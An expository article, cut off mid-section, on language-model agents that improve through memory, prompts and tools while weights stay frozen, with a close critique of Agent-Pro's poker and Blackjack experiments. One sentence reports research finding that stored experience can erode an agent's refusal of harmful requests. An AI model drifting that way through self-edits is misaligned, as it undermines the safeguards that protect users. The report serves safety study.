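# Language-model agents that learn from experience without changing the model's weights

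## Agents that learn while the model's weights stay fixed

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model receives a description of a task and outputs an action, such as a web search, a database query or a few lines of Python. Another program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then outputs the next action. The loop continues until the task is finished or the surrounding software stops it.

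Some language-model agents get better at their work while the model's weights, the numbers that define it, stay as its developer released them. Such a model is called frozen. These agents improve through changes to the text and code around the model, such as the standing instructions, the notes from earlier tasks and the functions the model can use.

### The model and its harness

A language model retains nothing between calls. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a mathematical function that takes in text and returns text, so any information about what happened after training has to be in the input, usually called the context. The context's length is limited, and the computation a standard model needs grows with the square of that length. A chatbot can seem to recall the start of a conversation because the surrounding software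 pastes the earlier messages back into the context.

The software surrounding the model is called the harness. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a model plus its harness. The harness assembles the context, runs the code that the model asks for, keeps records and decides when to stop. It also contains the workflow, which is the order of steps and, where several models work together, how they divide the work. Shah and Kathrotia argue in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) that an agent's success depends as much on the harness as on the weights, and that a harness tuned for one model often works badly with another.

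A function is a named piece of code that the agent can call. The context lists the available functions with a short description of each. To call one, the model writes a request with the arguments filled in, and the harness runs the code and returns the result as text. Much of the literature uses "tool" for the same thing, or "skill" when the code or text sets out a reusable procedure.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task: the agent's observations, written reasoning and actions, and the outcome. The policy is the rule that determines what the agent does next from what it has seen. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) write the policy as depending on both the model and the context. An agent with a frozen model can therefore learn through changes to its context, because these change its behaviour, and so its policy, while the weights stay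 the same.

A few lines of text can change what a large model does because of an ability researchers call in-context learning. If the context contains three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word alone, the model will usually supply the French. The weights don't change, and the effect disappears when the examples leave the context. The harness makes the effect last by storing useful text and putting it back into the context later.

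### What it means to change the weights

Ordinary training works through gradient updates. A training program shows the model an example and computes a single number, the loss, which is high if the model gave the right answer a low probability. Calculus then yields a slope for every weight: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. The program moves each weight $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss $L$,

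$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and goes on to the next batch of examples. Models have from millions to more than a trillion weights, and a person who looked at the changed values could not tell what the model had learned.

Fine-tuning applies such updates to a model that has finished its general training, using a smaller, more specific dataset. A company might fine-tune a model on its support conversations so that it answers in the company's tone.

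In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and the updates make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. This does not require a correct answer for the model to copy.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at one task and scores them against each other. If two of eight attempts succeed, the updates make the model more likely to produce attempts like those two and less likely to produce attempts like the other six. If all eight fail, comparing them provides no information.

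Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the compute and memory needed for fine-tuning by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small add-on. The add-on is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to one of the model's large weight matrices. An agent that learns through LoRA does not have a frozen model in the sense used above, because the add-on changes the computation inside the model.

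### The general update rule

One formula covers both routes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent by four components that can change, $\theta = (\mathcal{M}, mem, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. The agent attempts a task and leaves a trajectory $\tau$. Feedback $r$ comes back, perhaps a score, a failed test or the model's own critique. An update rule $f$ then maps all of this to new components:

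$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r).$$

The next task starts from $\theta'$, and so on down the sequence. The designer looks for a rule $f$ that maximizes the agent's total performance over the tasks.

With a frozen model the first component stays put, and the rule reduces to

$$(\mathcal{M}, mem', \mathcal{T}', \mathcal{W}') = f(\theta, \tau, r).$$

None of the four components is specifically for standing instructions. Gao and colleagues group instructions and memory together as context, and it makes sense to read $mem$ the same way here. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through long series of tasks, uses an even simpler division. It groups everything retained outside the weights into one "state", and only that state changes when the model is frozen.

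Suppose an agent adding up supplier invoices reads 03/04 as the fourth of March when the supplier meant the third of April. The total is wrong, and a checking program rejects it. The agent could be corrected without changing the model's weights, by adding a note to its memory that this supplier puts the day first, a function to its tools that parses this supplier's dates, or a step to its workflow that compares each date with the delivery slip before calculating the total.

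In most of these systems, another call to a language model, with ordinary code around it, computes $f$. *Self-Harness* (2026) uses the agent's own frozen model. The program sorts failed attempts into patterns, the model proposes limited edits to the harness, and only those that pass evaluation are added. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) instead tests a separate teacher model that writes notes for a small frozen agent.

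The comparison with training is limited, though, because a language model's suggested edit is an informed guess, whereas a small enough gradient step is mathematically guaranteed to lower the loss on the examples at hand. Somebody has to run the agent again to find out whether the edit helped.

### What counts as learning

Learning here means a lasting change, caused by experience, that improves an agent's performance on later tasks. Many things can improve an agent's output without meeting this definition. The definition is close to the test that Gao and colleagues set for a "self-evolving" agent, whose updates must come from its experience, persist and change its policy. They also require some exploration or learning that the agent starts by itself, which this definition does not. But they only require an update to aim at better performance, while this definition requires an actual improvement,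 so an edit that leaves the agent no better is an update but not learning.

The invoice agent gives some hard cases.

Suppose the agent sees the rejection, rereads the dates and gets the total right on a second attempt. Nothing carries over after the task, so next month's context won't include the mistake and the agent will probably make it again. A retry within one task is error correction, which is outside the definition.

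Looking up documents is not learning by itself. If an agent finds a supplier's date convention in the accounting handbook and applies it, the handbook improves the result, but the experience changes neither the handbook nor the agent, which will have to search again next time. The lookup becomes part of learning if the agent writes what it found in its own notes and uses them later.

An employee might notice the agent's errors and add a line to its instructions. The change lasts and improves later work, but it came from the employee's judgement, so it is natural to say that a person improved the system. The case is less clear if the harness drafts the line from a failed trajectory and the employee only approves it. The content then comes from the agent's experience, so it seems fair to count the change as learning by the agent.

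Finally, the agent saves a lesson for next week: "this supplier writes the day first". This is the central case, but it counts as learning only if the harness puts the lesson back into the context when another invoice from that supplier arrives and the lesson then helps.

Much of what agents do with their notes does not meet the requirement about later tasks. In its review of earlier experiments, *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* concludes that lessons from failures fix the tasks they came from but rarely help with unseen ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern in methods that rewrite prompts, which fit past trajectories quickly and then do much worse on future tasks. Edits made for one kind of task can also interfere with others. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out that an agent in real use handles many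 kinds of task with one shared harness, so an edit made for one applies to everything that follows. For example, an agent that has noted that the day comes first in dates can misread a bill from an American supplier.

### Two precursors from 2023

Both methods, learning from written lessons and learning from stored code, existed by the middle of 2023 and are still in use. The models of that time are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

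*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learns from written lessons. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead. The harness stores these accounts, usually only the last one to three, and the agent starts the task again with them in its context.

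On ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks played out in text (find a spatula in a drawer, cool a tomato in the fridge), the agent completed 130 tasks over 12 trials. It used a crude rule for when to reflect: it had repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. A baseline agent that restarted without reflecting stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. On HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia passages, baseline agents that tried again without reflecting solved none of the questions they had failed the first time, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

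By the definition above, *Reflexion* is a borderline case of learning, closer to retrying a task than to saving a lesson for later ones. Its notes came from experience and outlasted the attempt that produced them, but they were used almost entirely for further attempts at the same task. The main experiments did not test whether a note from one household task helped with a different one. Shinn and colleagues name two other weaknesses: the method depends on the model's ability to judge its own work, and it has no formal guarantee of success.

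In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that wrote programs and saved them for later use in Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and craft better tools. GPT-4, which they could access only through text, proposed a task suited to the agent's current state and wrote a program to carry it out. The harness ran the program and returned any errors and observations from the game, which GPT-4 used to revise the code for up to four rounds. A separate GPT-4 call judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the harness stored the program in a library with a description of what it did. For each later task, the harness retrieved the five programs whose descriptions best matched the task.

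This passes the test of learning much more clearly, because Wang and colleagues also emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and set it four tasks it had not seen. The agent succeeded in all 12 attempts, three at each task, with its library and in 11 of 12 without it. The stored skills mainly saved time, as the agent needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task with them and 26 to 36 without them. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, somewhat. It succeeded in four of 12 attempts with the library and none without it. With only three attempts per task, these results demonstrate that stored code can carry over to new tasks but give little indication of how much it helps in general.

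### Offline and online learning

An agent can do its learning before anyone relies on it, or while it works.

In offline learning, an agent practises on a fixed set of tasks, and its developers then freeze the resulting agent and deploy it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *Offline Training of Language Model Agents with Functions as Learnable Weights*. Their AgentOptimizer is a language model that edits an agent's functions between rounds of practice. They test the agent on held-out tasks, which they did not use for learning or for choosing between versions.

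In reinforcement learning, "offline" means learning from a fixed log of past behaviour, without any new actions. In the sense used here, an agent in offline training keeps acting, and may repeat its whole set of practice tasks after every edit. The method therefore needs tasks that can be repeated without harm, such as mathematics problems, which rules out tasks like sending emails to real customers.

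In online learning, the agent keeps updating during use. It handles a task, receives feedback, changes its notes or functions, and uses the changed versions on the next task. This lets it adapt to changes such as a new supplier or a new software version. However, each update affects real work, and a bad one stays in effect until someone or something removes it.

*Continual Learning Exam* presents a recent benchmark of 120 tasks from professional life. Each task is a ladder of five assignments, or levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. All 17 combinations of model and harness in the study kept the model's weights fixed and carried stored state from task to task. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the ladders.

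These figures depend on both the difficulty of the assignments and the agent's ability to build on earlier ones, so a low score alone doesn't prove poor learning. Agents in the study could also revise a failed submission once after detailed feedback, which raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Most of that gain presumably came from the retry, though the feedback could also help agents on later levels.

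### Why leave the weights alone

The simplest reason to keep the weights fixed is lack of access to them. The owners of many of the strongest models sell use of them but do not release the weights. A customer who can only send and receive text can change only the harness. Zhang and colleagues assume this situation for the AgentOptimizer.

Cost is another reason to keep the weights fixed. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* notes that retraining a large model after every working session would be far too expensive. Van Duijn and colleagues add that for most applications, even the cheaper forms of fine-tuning would be too slow to absorb new information while a user waits, whereas writing a line to a file takes almost no time. Learning in the harness also costs money, though. Offline practice requires running the agent repeatedly, and Zhang and colleagues tested the AgentOptimizer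 on samples from their benchmarks because the OpenAI fees for the full sets would have been too high. The stored text also takes up room in the context, and the user pays for it again at every call.

A person can also read the update. A new instruction is a sentence and a new function is a piece of code, so an engineer can inspect, correct or delete either one, which nobody can do with a lesson spread over billions of weights. This helps anyone who has to answer for what an agent does, but only if somebody reads the updates. Even a note that seems harmless can have bad effects. Shao and colleagues found that stored experience alone could make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests.

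The last reason to keep the weights fixed is that an agent may have only a few dozen relevant trajectories, and fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode a model's general abilities. A language model can sometimes draw a usable rule from a single failure, because its training has given it a lot of knowledge about that kind of situation. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) relied on this ability in *Agent-Pro*, an agent that plays Blackjack and Texas Hold'em. They judged it too costly to train a large model by reinforcement learning, and instead had the model review its past games and write its conclusions into its own instructions.

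## Policy-level reflection: revising an agent's strategy after whole games

An agent often finds out how well it did only after a long series of actions, and the result does not show which action was at fault. Poker is one example. In Limit Texas Hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Five shared community cards then appear in stages, with three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. The players bet before the flop and after each stage. They can fold (give up the hand), check (stay in without adding chips), call (match the current bet) or raise the bet by a fixed amount. The best five-card hand among the remaining players wins the pot.

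In their paper on Agent-Pro, Zhang and colleagues show a hand that a plain language-model agent played with the king of clubs and the ten of hearts. The community cards were a seven, a five, a four, a three and a two. The agent had only a king high, while any opponent with an ace or a six had a straight. The agent took 11 actions, including two raises on the river, and its only feedback was the loss of 15 points.

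Action-level reflection uses a written critique to correct a particular action or retry the same task. It works well when the environment responds to each action, as when a program crashes and prints an error. In the poker hand, the mistake could be the opening raise, one of the later calls, or the raises on the river, or there may be no mistake at all, since good play also loses to bad luck. Even a correct judgment of one action would help little, because the agent will almost never see the same cards and bets again. A poker player also can't retry the hand the way the agent in *Reflexion* retried its tasks.

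In policy-level reflection, the model reviews the whole trajectory and the beliefs behind its actions, then revises the agent's standing instructions. A useful revision after this hand might be to stop raising on the river with only a high card, advice that applies to many other hands.

### Stating beliefs before acting

Before each action, Agent-Pro's model writes two short passages. The self-belief covers its own cards, its plan and the risks. The world-belief covers the opponents and what they might hold. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from theory of mind, the psychologists' term for people's ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to themselves and others. They write the step as

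$$\xi_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\mathcal{H}_{0:t},\, s_{t+1},\, o_{t+1},\, a^{op_1}_{t+1},\, \xi_t).$$

The agent uses its policy $\pi$ to generate new beliefs $\xi_{t+1}$ and an action $a_{t+1}$ from the history of the game so far $\mathcal{H}_{0:t}$, its private cards $s_{t+1}$, the public information $o_{t+1}$, the latest action of the opponent who plays just before it, and its previous beliefs $\xi_t$. Learning changes the policy only through the prompt.

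A "belief" here is just text, but it can reveal a mistake that the action alone doesn't show. Agent-Pro also played the king and ten after its training, and lost 8 points instead of 15. When it called on the river, it wrote that an ace or a six could still give it a straight, although all five community cards had already been dealt.

### From a lost game to new instructions

When Agent-Pro loses a game, the model reviews the full record, including its written beliefs, the final scores and any cards the opponents revealed. The prompt instructs the model to check the beliefs for correctness (whether they agree with how the game turned out), consistency (whether any belief or action contradicts itself) and rationality (whether they captured the opponents' real intentions), and to identify why it lost and which beliefs contributed to the loss. The Blackjack version leaves out the rationality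 check, presumably because the dealer follows a fixed rule and has no intentions to read.

Another call to the model then turns this review into instructions of two kinds. The Behavioral Guideline contains a goal, some strategies and, if the game was typical, a record of the game as a demonstration. World Modeling contains rules that are easy to overlook and, in poker, a description of each opponent's style. In symbols,

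$$\text{Instruction}^{n+1} \leftarrow \text{LLM}\left(\mathcal{H}^n_{0:T},\ \{\xi^n_1, \xi^n_2, \ldots\},\ R^n,\ S^n\right),$$

where $R^n$ is what the agent could observe at the end of game $n$, such as the revealed cards, and $S^n$ is the final scores.

One instruction that Agent-Pro learned in poker is that with a weak hand, "adopting a conservative approach and waiting for the flop can be wise". The instruction also advises against raising in the meantime and recommends folding if the flop does not help. Beginner's guides to poker contain similar advice, which was surely in GPT-4's training data. The instruction probably helps by getting the model to apply what it learned in training.

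Agent-Pro reviews its play only after losses, so it misses errors in hands it wins. In another of the published hands, it held the king and two of hearts but described them as "off-suit", which means of different suits. The flop then brought two more kings and the agent won 50 points, so it would never have reviewed that error. Conversely, after a loss, a sound belief can look incorrect because the cards fell badly.

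### Replaying the game

Agent-Pro tests a new instruction by adding it to the prompt and replaying the lost game with the same opponents and starting conditions. It keeps the instruction if the score improves. Otherwise, the model writes another, and after three failed retries Agent-Pro discards the game.

Replaying a game is a weak test of an instruction. Zhang and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a good deal of randomness in their output, so a replay can go better by chance. The test also favours cautious instructions, because the agent had lost many chips in the training games and an instruction to fold early will improve the score on nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that success in a replay does not show that the instruction generalizes, and they add a test on other games.

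### The evaluation score

Comparing policies on new games requires some control for luck. For a game with $K$ opponents, and so $K+1$ players, Agent-Pro takes one deal and plays it repeatedly, rotating both the hands and the playing order. This produces $(K+1)^2$ games, in which every player gets every hand and every position. The policy's score is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{(K+1)^2} \sum_{j=1}^{(K+1)^2} \left[ S_j(\text{our}) - \max_i S_j(op_i) \right],$$

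where $S_j(\text{our})$ is the agent's score in game $j$ and $S_j(op_i)$ is the score of opponent $i$ in that game.

Suppose the agent plays two opponents, A and B, and all three are equally good. Whoever has the strong hand wins 6 chips, whoever has the middling hand loses 4, and whoever has the weak hand folds early and loses 2. If the playing order makes no difference, the nine games consist of these three results, three times each:

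| Agent's hand | Agent | A | B | Agent minus best opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6 | −4 | −2 | 8 |
| Middling | −4 | −2 | 6 | −10 |
| Weak | −2 | 6 | −4 | −8 |

Each player averages zero, but $\Delta = (8 - 10 - 8)/3 \approx -3.3$. Equal players get a negative $\Delta$ because the formula subtracts the best opponent's score in each game, and in most games some opponent has been lucky.

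Now suppose a revised policy wins 8 chips with the strong hand, loses 2 with the middling hand and loses 1 with the weak one, while the best opponent in those games scores −3, 4 and 5. The agent now averages a gain of about 1.7 chips a game, so overall it wins chips from the other players combined. The differences are 11, −6 and −6, so $\Delta$ is still negative, at about −0.3.

Zhang and colleagues describe $\Delta$ as the agent's gain relative to the strongest opponent. It would make more sense to measure this by averaging each player's score first and then subtracting the highest opponent's average from the agent's, which would make $\Delta$ zero for equal players.

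The search only compares one policy's $\Delta$ with another's, so the negative starting point matters little. But the size of the penalty depends on how many chips change hands. If all three equal players bet half as much, $\Delta$ would rise from −3.3 to −1.7 without anyone playing better. A policy can therefore raise its score somewhat by keeping pots small, as well as by winning.

### Searching over candidate policies

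When the model revises a policy, it can write up to eight candidates. Agent-Pro scores them one at a time, adopts the first whose $\Delta$ is higher than the current policy's, and continues from there. If all eight fail, it returns to the previous step and tries another candidate from that earlier set. This depth-first search ends when nothing improves the policy further or the training games run out. Agent-Pro then selects the policy with the highest $\Delta$ anywhere in the tree.

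Each evaluation used only two deals, drawn from a development set of 20. With four players, each deal has 16 arrangements, so a candidate played 32 games. But two deals cover very few of the situations that come up in poker. Picking the highest of many such scores also favours candidates that were merely lucky.

### Blackjack

In Blackjack, a player tries to finish closer to 21 points than the dealer without going over. The player can hit (take another card) or stand (stop), while the dealer has to keep drawing until reaching 17. Zhang and colleagues considered the game simple enough to leave out the replays and the search. The agent reflected on 50 lost games and then played 900 new ones. The table lists the percentage of games won by four models:

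| Agent | Qwen-72B | Llama-2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.3 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| ReAct | 30.9 | 11.8 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Agent-Pro, beliefs only | 34.1 | 8.0 | 37.4 | 40.6 |
| Agent-Pro, beliefs and learning | 36.2 | 23.1 | 38.2 | 40.4 |

The plain agent outputs only an action. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model writes out some reasoning before it acts. ReAct alone, without any learning, accounted for most of the improvement over the plain agent. Learning raised Llama-2-70B's win rate by 15 percentage points but made little difference to the other models, and GPT-4 did not gain from it.

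Chance could account for most of the small differences. The standard error of a win rate $p$ over $n$ games is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for a 40 per cent win rate over 900 games is 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is then about 3.2 points for one agent, and about 4.5 for the difference between two agents that play separate games. Zhang and colleagues averaged five repeats of each test. If these were fully independent, the margins would fall to about 1.4 and 2.0 points, but repeats of the same deals share some of the same luck, and the published table gives no measure of spread. The gain for Llama-2-70B is far too large to be luck. The 0.8 points that GPT-3.5 gained from learning and the 0.2 that GPT-4 lost are well within the margin, and the 2.1 points for Qwen-72B are borderline at best.

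GPT-4 may have had little room to improve. Two players trained by reinforcement learning, DQN (deep Q-network) and DMC (Deep Monte Carlo), won 40.0 and 41.9 per cent of the same 900 games, and a human player won 37.1 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that Agent-Pro plays more rationally because it considers the dealer's visible card. They report that it tends to stand when that card is high and hit when it is low, on the grounds that a dealer with a high card is more likely to go over 21. This is backwards, because a dealer showing a five always has to draw at least one more card and goes over more often than a dealer showing a ten, who often has a finished hand. In one of their examples, Agent-Pro correctly stood with 15 points against a dealer's four because the dealer would have to keep drawing, and the dealer did go over. Either the description of the general pattern is wrong,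 or the agents were following a bad rule.

### Limit Texas Hold'em

The poker experiment used the whole method. DQN, DMC and a plain GPT-3.5 agent filled three seats at the table, and the agent under test took the fourth. Zhang and colleagues dealt 500 random hands and kept 167 on which the agent had lost heavily, for training. The final test used 100 new deals in all 16 arrangements, or 1,600 games. The table gives the average number of chips won or lost by the agent under test:

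| Agent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −1.1 | 1.4 | −2.2 |
| ReAct | −0.3 | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| Agent-Pro, beliefs only | −0.1 | 2.7 | −1.8 |
| Agent-Pro, beliefs and learning | 1.2 | 4.3 | −1.4 |

With GPT-4, stating beliefs raised the average from 1.4 chips to 2.7, and learning then raised it to 4.3. ReAct reached 2.2, so much of the first increase probably came from writing out any reasoning at all, and perhaps half a chip came from the beliefs in particular. A human player in the same seat averaged 5.7.

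Extra computation does not seem to explain the result. GPT-4 averaged 1.5 chips when it produced several answers and took the most common one, and 1.1 chips when several copies of the model debated the action.

More than half of the gain came from DQN, the weakest player, which lost 1.7 more chips per game on average than in the games against plain GPT-4. DMC and GPT-3.5 each did 0.6 chips worse. Agent-Pro with GPT-4 finished well ahead of DMC, by 4.3 chips to 1.1. With GPT-3.5 it finished slightly behind DMC, and with Llama-2-70B far behind.

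The results do not include a fair test against action-level reflection. Zhang and colleagues list a baseline called "Reflexion", which averaged 1.2 chips with GPT-4, but they only prompted the model to check its answer once more before acting. The model received no feedback on the outcome and carried no notes forward, so the baseline lacked the parts of the original Reflexion method that make learning possible.

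### Which parts of the method matter

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Agent-Pro's gains could come simply from having examples of poker in the prompt. They gave the plain GPT-4 agent complete records of past games. Its average fell from 1.4 chips to 0.9 with three winning games, rose to 2.0 with three losing games, and was 1.5 with all six, well below Agent-Pro's 4.3 in every case. They suggest that the model had nothing to learn from the winning games because they were easy ones it would have won anyway.

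They also kept the learning but removed the beliefs, so that the model had only the cards, actions and results to reflect on. With GPT-4, the average was 1.4 chips with neither part, 2.7 with beliefs alone, 2.5 with learning alone and 4.3 with both. Each part alone added a little over a chip. Together they added 2.9 chips, half a chip more than the sum of their separate gains, but a difference that small could easily be noise.

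The instructions were worse without the beliefs. Agent-Pro had learned to wait for the flop with a weak hand and then fold if the flop did not help. The version without beliefs wrote that caution "could potentially be somewhat beneficial, or at least not entirely disadvantageous", which seems too vague to act on. One pair of instructions doesn't prove much, but it makes sense that a model would write vaguer advice when it has a record of its actions but not the reasons for them.

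### Different models learn to play differently

The same procedure produced quite different playing styles depending on the underlying model. With GPT-4, Agent-Pro became flexible and sometimes bluffed with a bad hand to test its opponents. With GPT-3.5, it was cautious and tended to fold in the later stages. With Llama-2-70B, it came to fold at the start of the game, which limits its losses to the first few chips.

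Zhang and colleagues tested the agents after every ten rounds of learning. The GPT versions improved quickly at first, but Llama-2-70B got worse during the first half of its training and recovered only in the second. It finished 0.8 chips above the plain agent but was still losing. Folding early is reasonable for a weak player, so it may have been the best policy Llama-2-70B could carry out. The method could also have caused it, since both the replays of heavy losses and the formula for $\Delta$ favour small pots. Zhang and colleagues did not run an experiment to distinguish these explanations.

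With GPT-4, Agent-Pro also went through a cautious stage. On 20 difficult deals that Zhang and colleagues picked by hand, the plain agent often folded before the flop. Early in its training, Agent-Pro both folded and raised less often before the flop than the plain agent did. By the end of training it folded even less, but raised more often again. It improved most with medium-strength hands, where the right decision depends most on the other players.

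The choice of model also made a large difference in the board game *Settlers of Catan*. Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Agents of Change*, had one agent rewrite another's prompt over ten rounds, with five games after each rewrite. The playing agent then used the best prompt in ten games against a conventional search program. A player needs ten victory points to win. With GPT-4o, the average score rose from 3.6 points with a minimal prompt to 4.4 with the best rewritten one. It rose from 3.7 to 7.2 with Claude 3.7, but only from 3.6 to 3.7 with Mistral Large. Ten games are too few to measure these gains precisely, and the agent that rewrote the prompts could also search the web, so the prompts were not based on experience alone.

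In both studies, the same language model played the game and wrote the advice, so a weaker model is worse both at diagnosing its losses and at following good advice. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the underlying model as a limitation of Agent-Pro.

### Whether agents act on the beliefs they state

Correcting a written belief helps only if the belief influences the action. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested this with three small models playing five card, dice and board games. At each decision, the model chose an action and then, in a separate call, estimated the probabilities of the opponent's possible hidden states. Kingston and colleagues calculated which actions would be best if that estimate were right. The models chose those actions 39 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 per cent expected by chance. In the games where a model's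 actions varied with the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo did slightly worse than chance.

Unlike the models in this set-up, Agent-Pro's model writes its belief and then its action in the same output, so the belief is in the context when the model chooses. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasoning with their actions in the same poker decisions and found that the two mostly agreed. In Limit Hold'em, an automated judge gave five models between 1.60 and 1.88 out of 2 for consistency, based on 20 samples per model. Clear failures still occurred, such as when a small Qwen model concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised.

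These results suggest that beliefs an agent writes before an action usually guide it, but that beliefs collected separately can be poor predictors of what the agent will do. A reviewer who corrects an agent's stated beliefs should still check that its play has changed, as Agent-Pro does by replaying the game.

### How far the results carry

Zhang and colleagues tested Agent-Pro on two card games, with models released in 2023, and did not compare it with a fine-tuned language model. In poker, the agent played the same three opponents in training and in the test. World Modeling contains notes on each opponent's style, so some of what the agent learned may be about how to beat these three players. The study can't show how much, because it did not test the agent against unfamiliar opponents.

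They argue that the method should extend to other complex tasks because Texas Hold'em is so large, with up to $10^{162}$ information sets (situations that a player can tell apart). But their appendix gives $10^{14}$ for the limit version that the agents played. In any case, a game's size is weak evidence that an agent that learns to play it could also learn other tasks, such as negotiating a contract.

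Stronger opponents would also have been a harder test for Agent-Pro. Dai and colleagues tested eight newer language models, none of which had learned from earlier games, at two-player Limit Hold'em in the same simulator. Each model played 100 games against each of four trained programs. All eight lost chips overall and lost to both DMC and DeepCFR, which approximates an equilibrium strategy (one that no opponent can exploit). GPT-4o lost 32 chips to DMC and 167 to DeepCFR. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect a significant gap between Agent-Pro and the best poker algorithms.

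Later work has extended the method but has not repeated the original experiment. *PolicyEvol-Agent* (Yu and Feng, 2025) describes an agent for Leduc Hold'em, a two-player game with a six-card deck. The agent's policy estimates the probability of each action given each type of card, and the agent revises these estimates as it plays, using what its opponent turned out to hold. It therefore learns online, during the test, whereas Agent-Pro learned before its test. Over 100 games against each opponent, the agent won 12 chips from DMC, 35 from CFR (an algorithm that computes equilibrium strategies) and 41 from Suspicion-Agent, an earlier language-model player. Without policy revision, it lost 23 chips to DMC, won 6 from CFR and lost 28 to Suspicion-Agent.

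All three changes are in the expected direction, but the totals are noisy. Up to 14 chips can change hands in a single game. If three or four typically do, luck alone would shift a 100-game total by 30 to 40 chips. The win over CFR needs particular caution because no player can expect to beat a true equilibrium strategy over many games if both take each position equally often. Either the agent was lucky or the CFR player fell short of equilibrium. Yu and Feng did not play their agent against Agent-Pro.

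There is better evidence that instructions can still improve the poker of much stronger models. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested three recent models in no-limit Hold'em against GTOWizard, a very strong poker program. Their PokerSkill system leaves the models' weights unchanged and uses a conventional program to analyse the situation, select the relevant advice and narrow the choice of actions. They measured losses in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand. Compared with an ordinary prompt, PokerSkill reduced losses from 132 to 57 for GPT-5.5, from 204 to 80 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 170 to 87 for Claude Opus 4.7.

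Li and colleagues argue that models play poorly with an ordinary prompt because they have trouble applying what they know. The models can explain the principles of poker but often choose the wrong one for a given hand. Agent-Pro's results fit this explanation, since fairly ordinary advice improved GPT-4's play. But experienced human players wrote all of PokerSkill's advice, which covers about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand. Li and colleagues did not test whether a model could write advice of that quality from its own games.

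## Functions as learnable parameters: training an agent by editing its tools

Agent-Pro writes its lessons as advice, which helps only if the model follows it at the right moment. An agent can also store a lesson as code. If the agent keeps making arithmetic mistakes when reading tables, a function that does the calculation removes that source of error whenever the agent calls it.

Zhang and colleagues (a different team from Agent-Pro's) use the AgentOptimizer to write and improve such functions between rounds of practice. At the start, their agent can only run Python code.

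### The analogy with training a model

The method borrows its structure from ordinary machine learning:

| Training a model | Training an agent |
|---|---|
| Weights | The functions the agent can call |
| Loss on the training examples | Share of training tasks the agent fails |
| Numerical optimizer that follows the gradient | Language model that reads trajectories and edits the functions |

If $S_{\mathcal{F}}$ is an agent with the set of functions $\mathcal{F}$, the goal is the set that fails least often on tasks the agent has not seen:

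$$\mathcal{F}^* = \arg\min_{\mathcal{F}} E[\text{Loss}(S_{\mathcal{F}}, \mathcal{D}_{test})].$$

Nobody can calculate this during training, so the AgentOptimizer looks for the set of functions with the lowest loss on the training tasks, $\hat{\mathcal{F}} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{F}} \text{Loss}(S_{\mathcal{F}}, \mathcal{D}_{train})$. This approach relies on the training and test tasks being similar.

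The analogy to training weights does not extend to the optimizer. Code has no gradient, so the language model has to guess what went wrong from the text of a failed attempt. If the agent gets a geometry problem wrong, it could have misread the question, called a function with a bug, passed bad arguments, or not called the right function even though it had it.

Edits to a function have no step size, and changing one character can break it completely. With 20 training problems, the score can change only in increments of five percentage points. Many edits therefore leave it unchanged, which gives the optimizer no information about whether they were slightly good or slightly bad.

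Functions also differ from weights in that they do nothing until the model calls them. A misleading description can lead the model to call a good function at the wrong time or not at all, so the optimizer has to get the description right as well as the code.

A similar analogy is popular for prompts, where some methods treat written criticism of a prompt as a "textual gradient". Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found that these methods often improve performance but that the gradient analogy does not accurately explain their behavior. They did not study functions, but the same caution seems right for the AgentOptimizer. The training vocabulary is useful for understanding the parts of the method, but it is a poor guide to what will happen when someone changes them.

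### How the AgentOptimizer makes an edit

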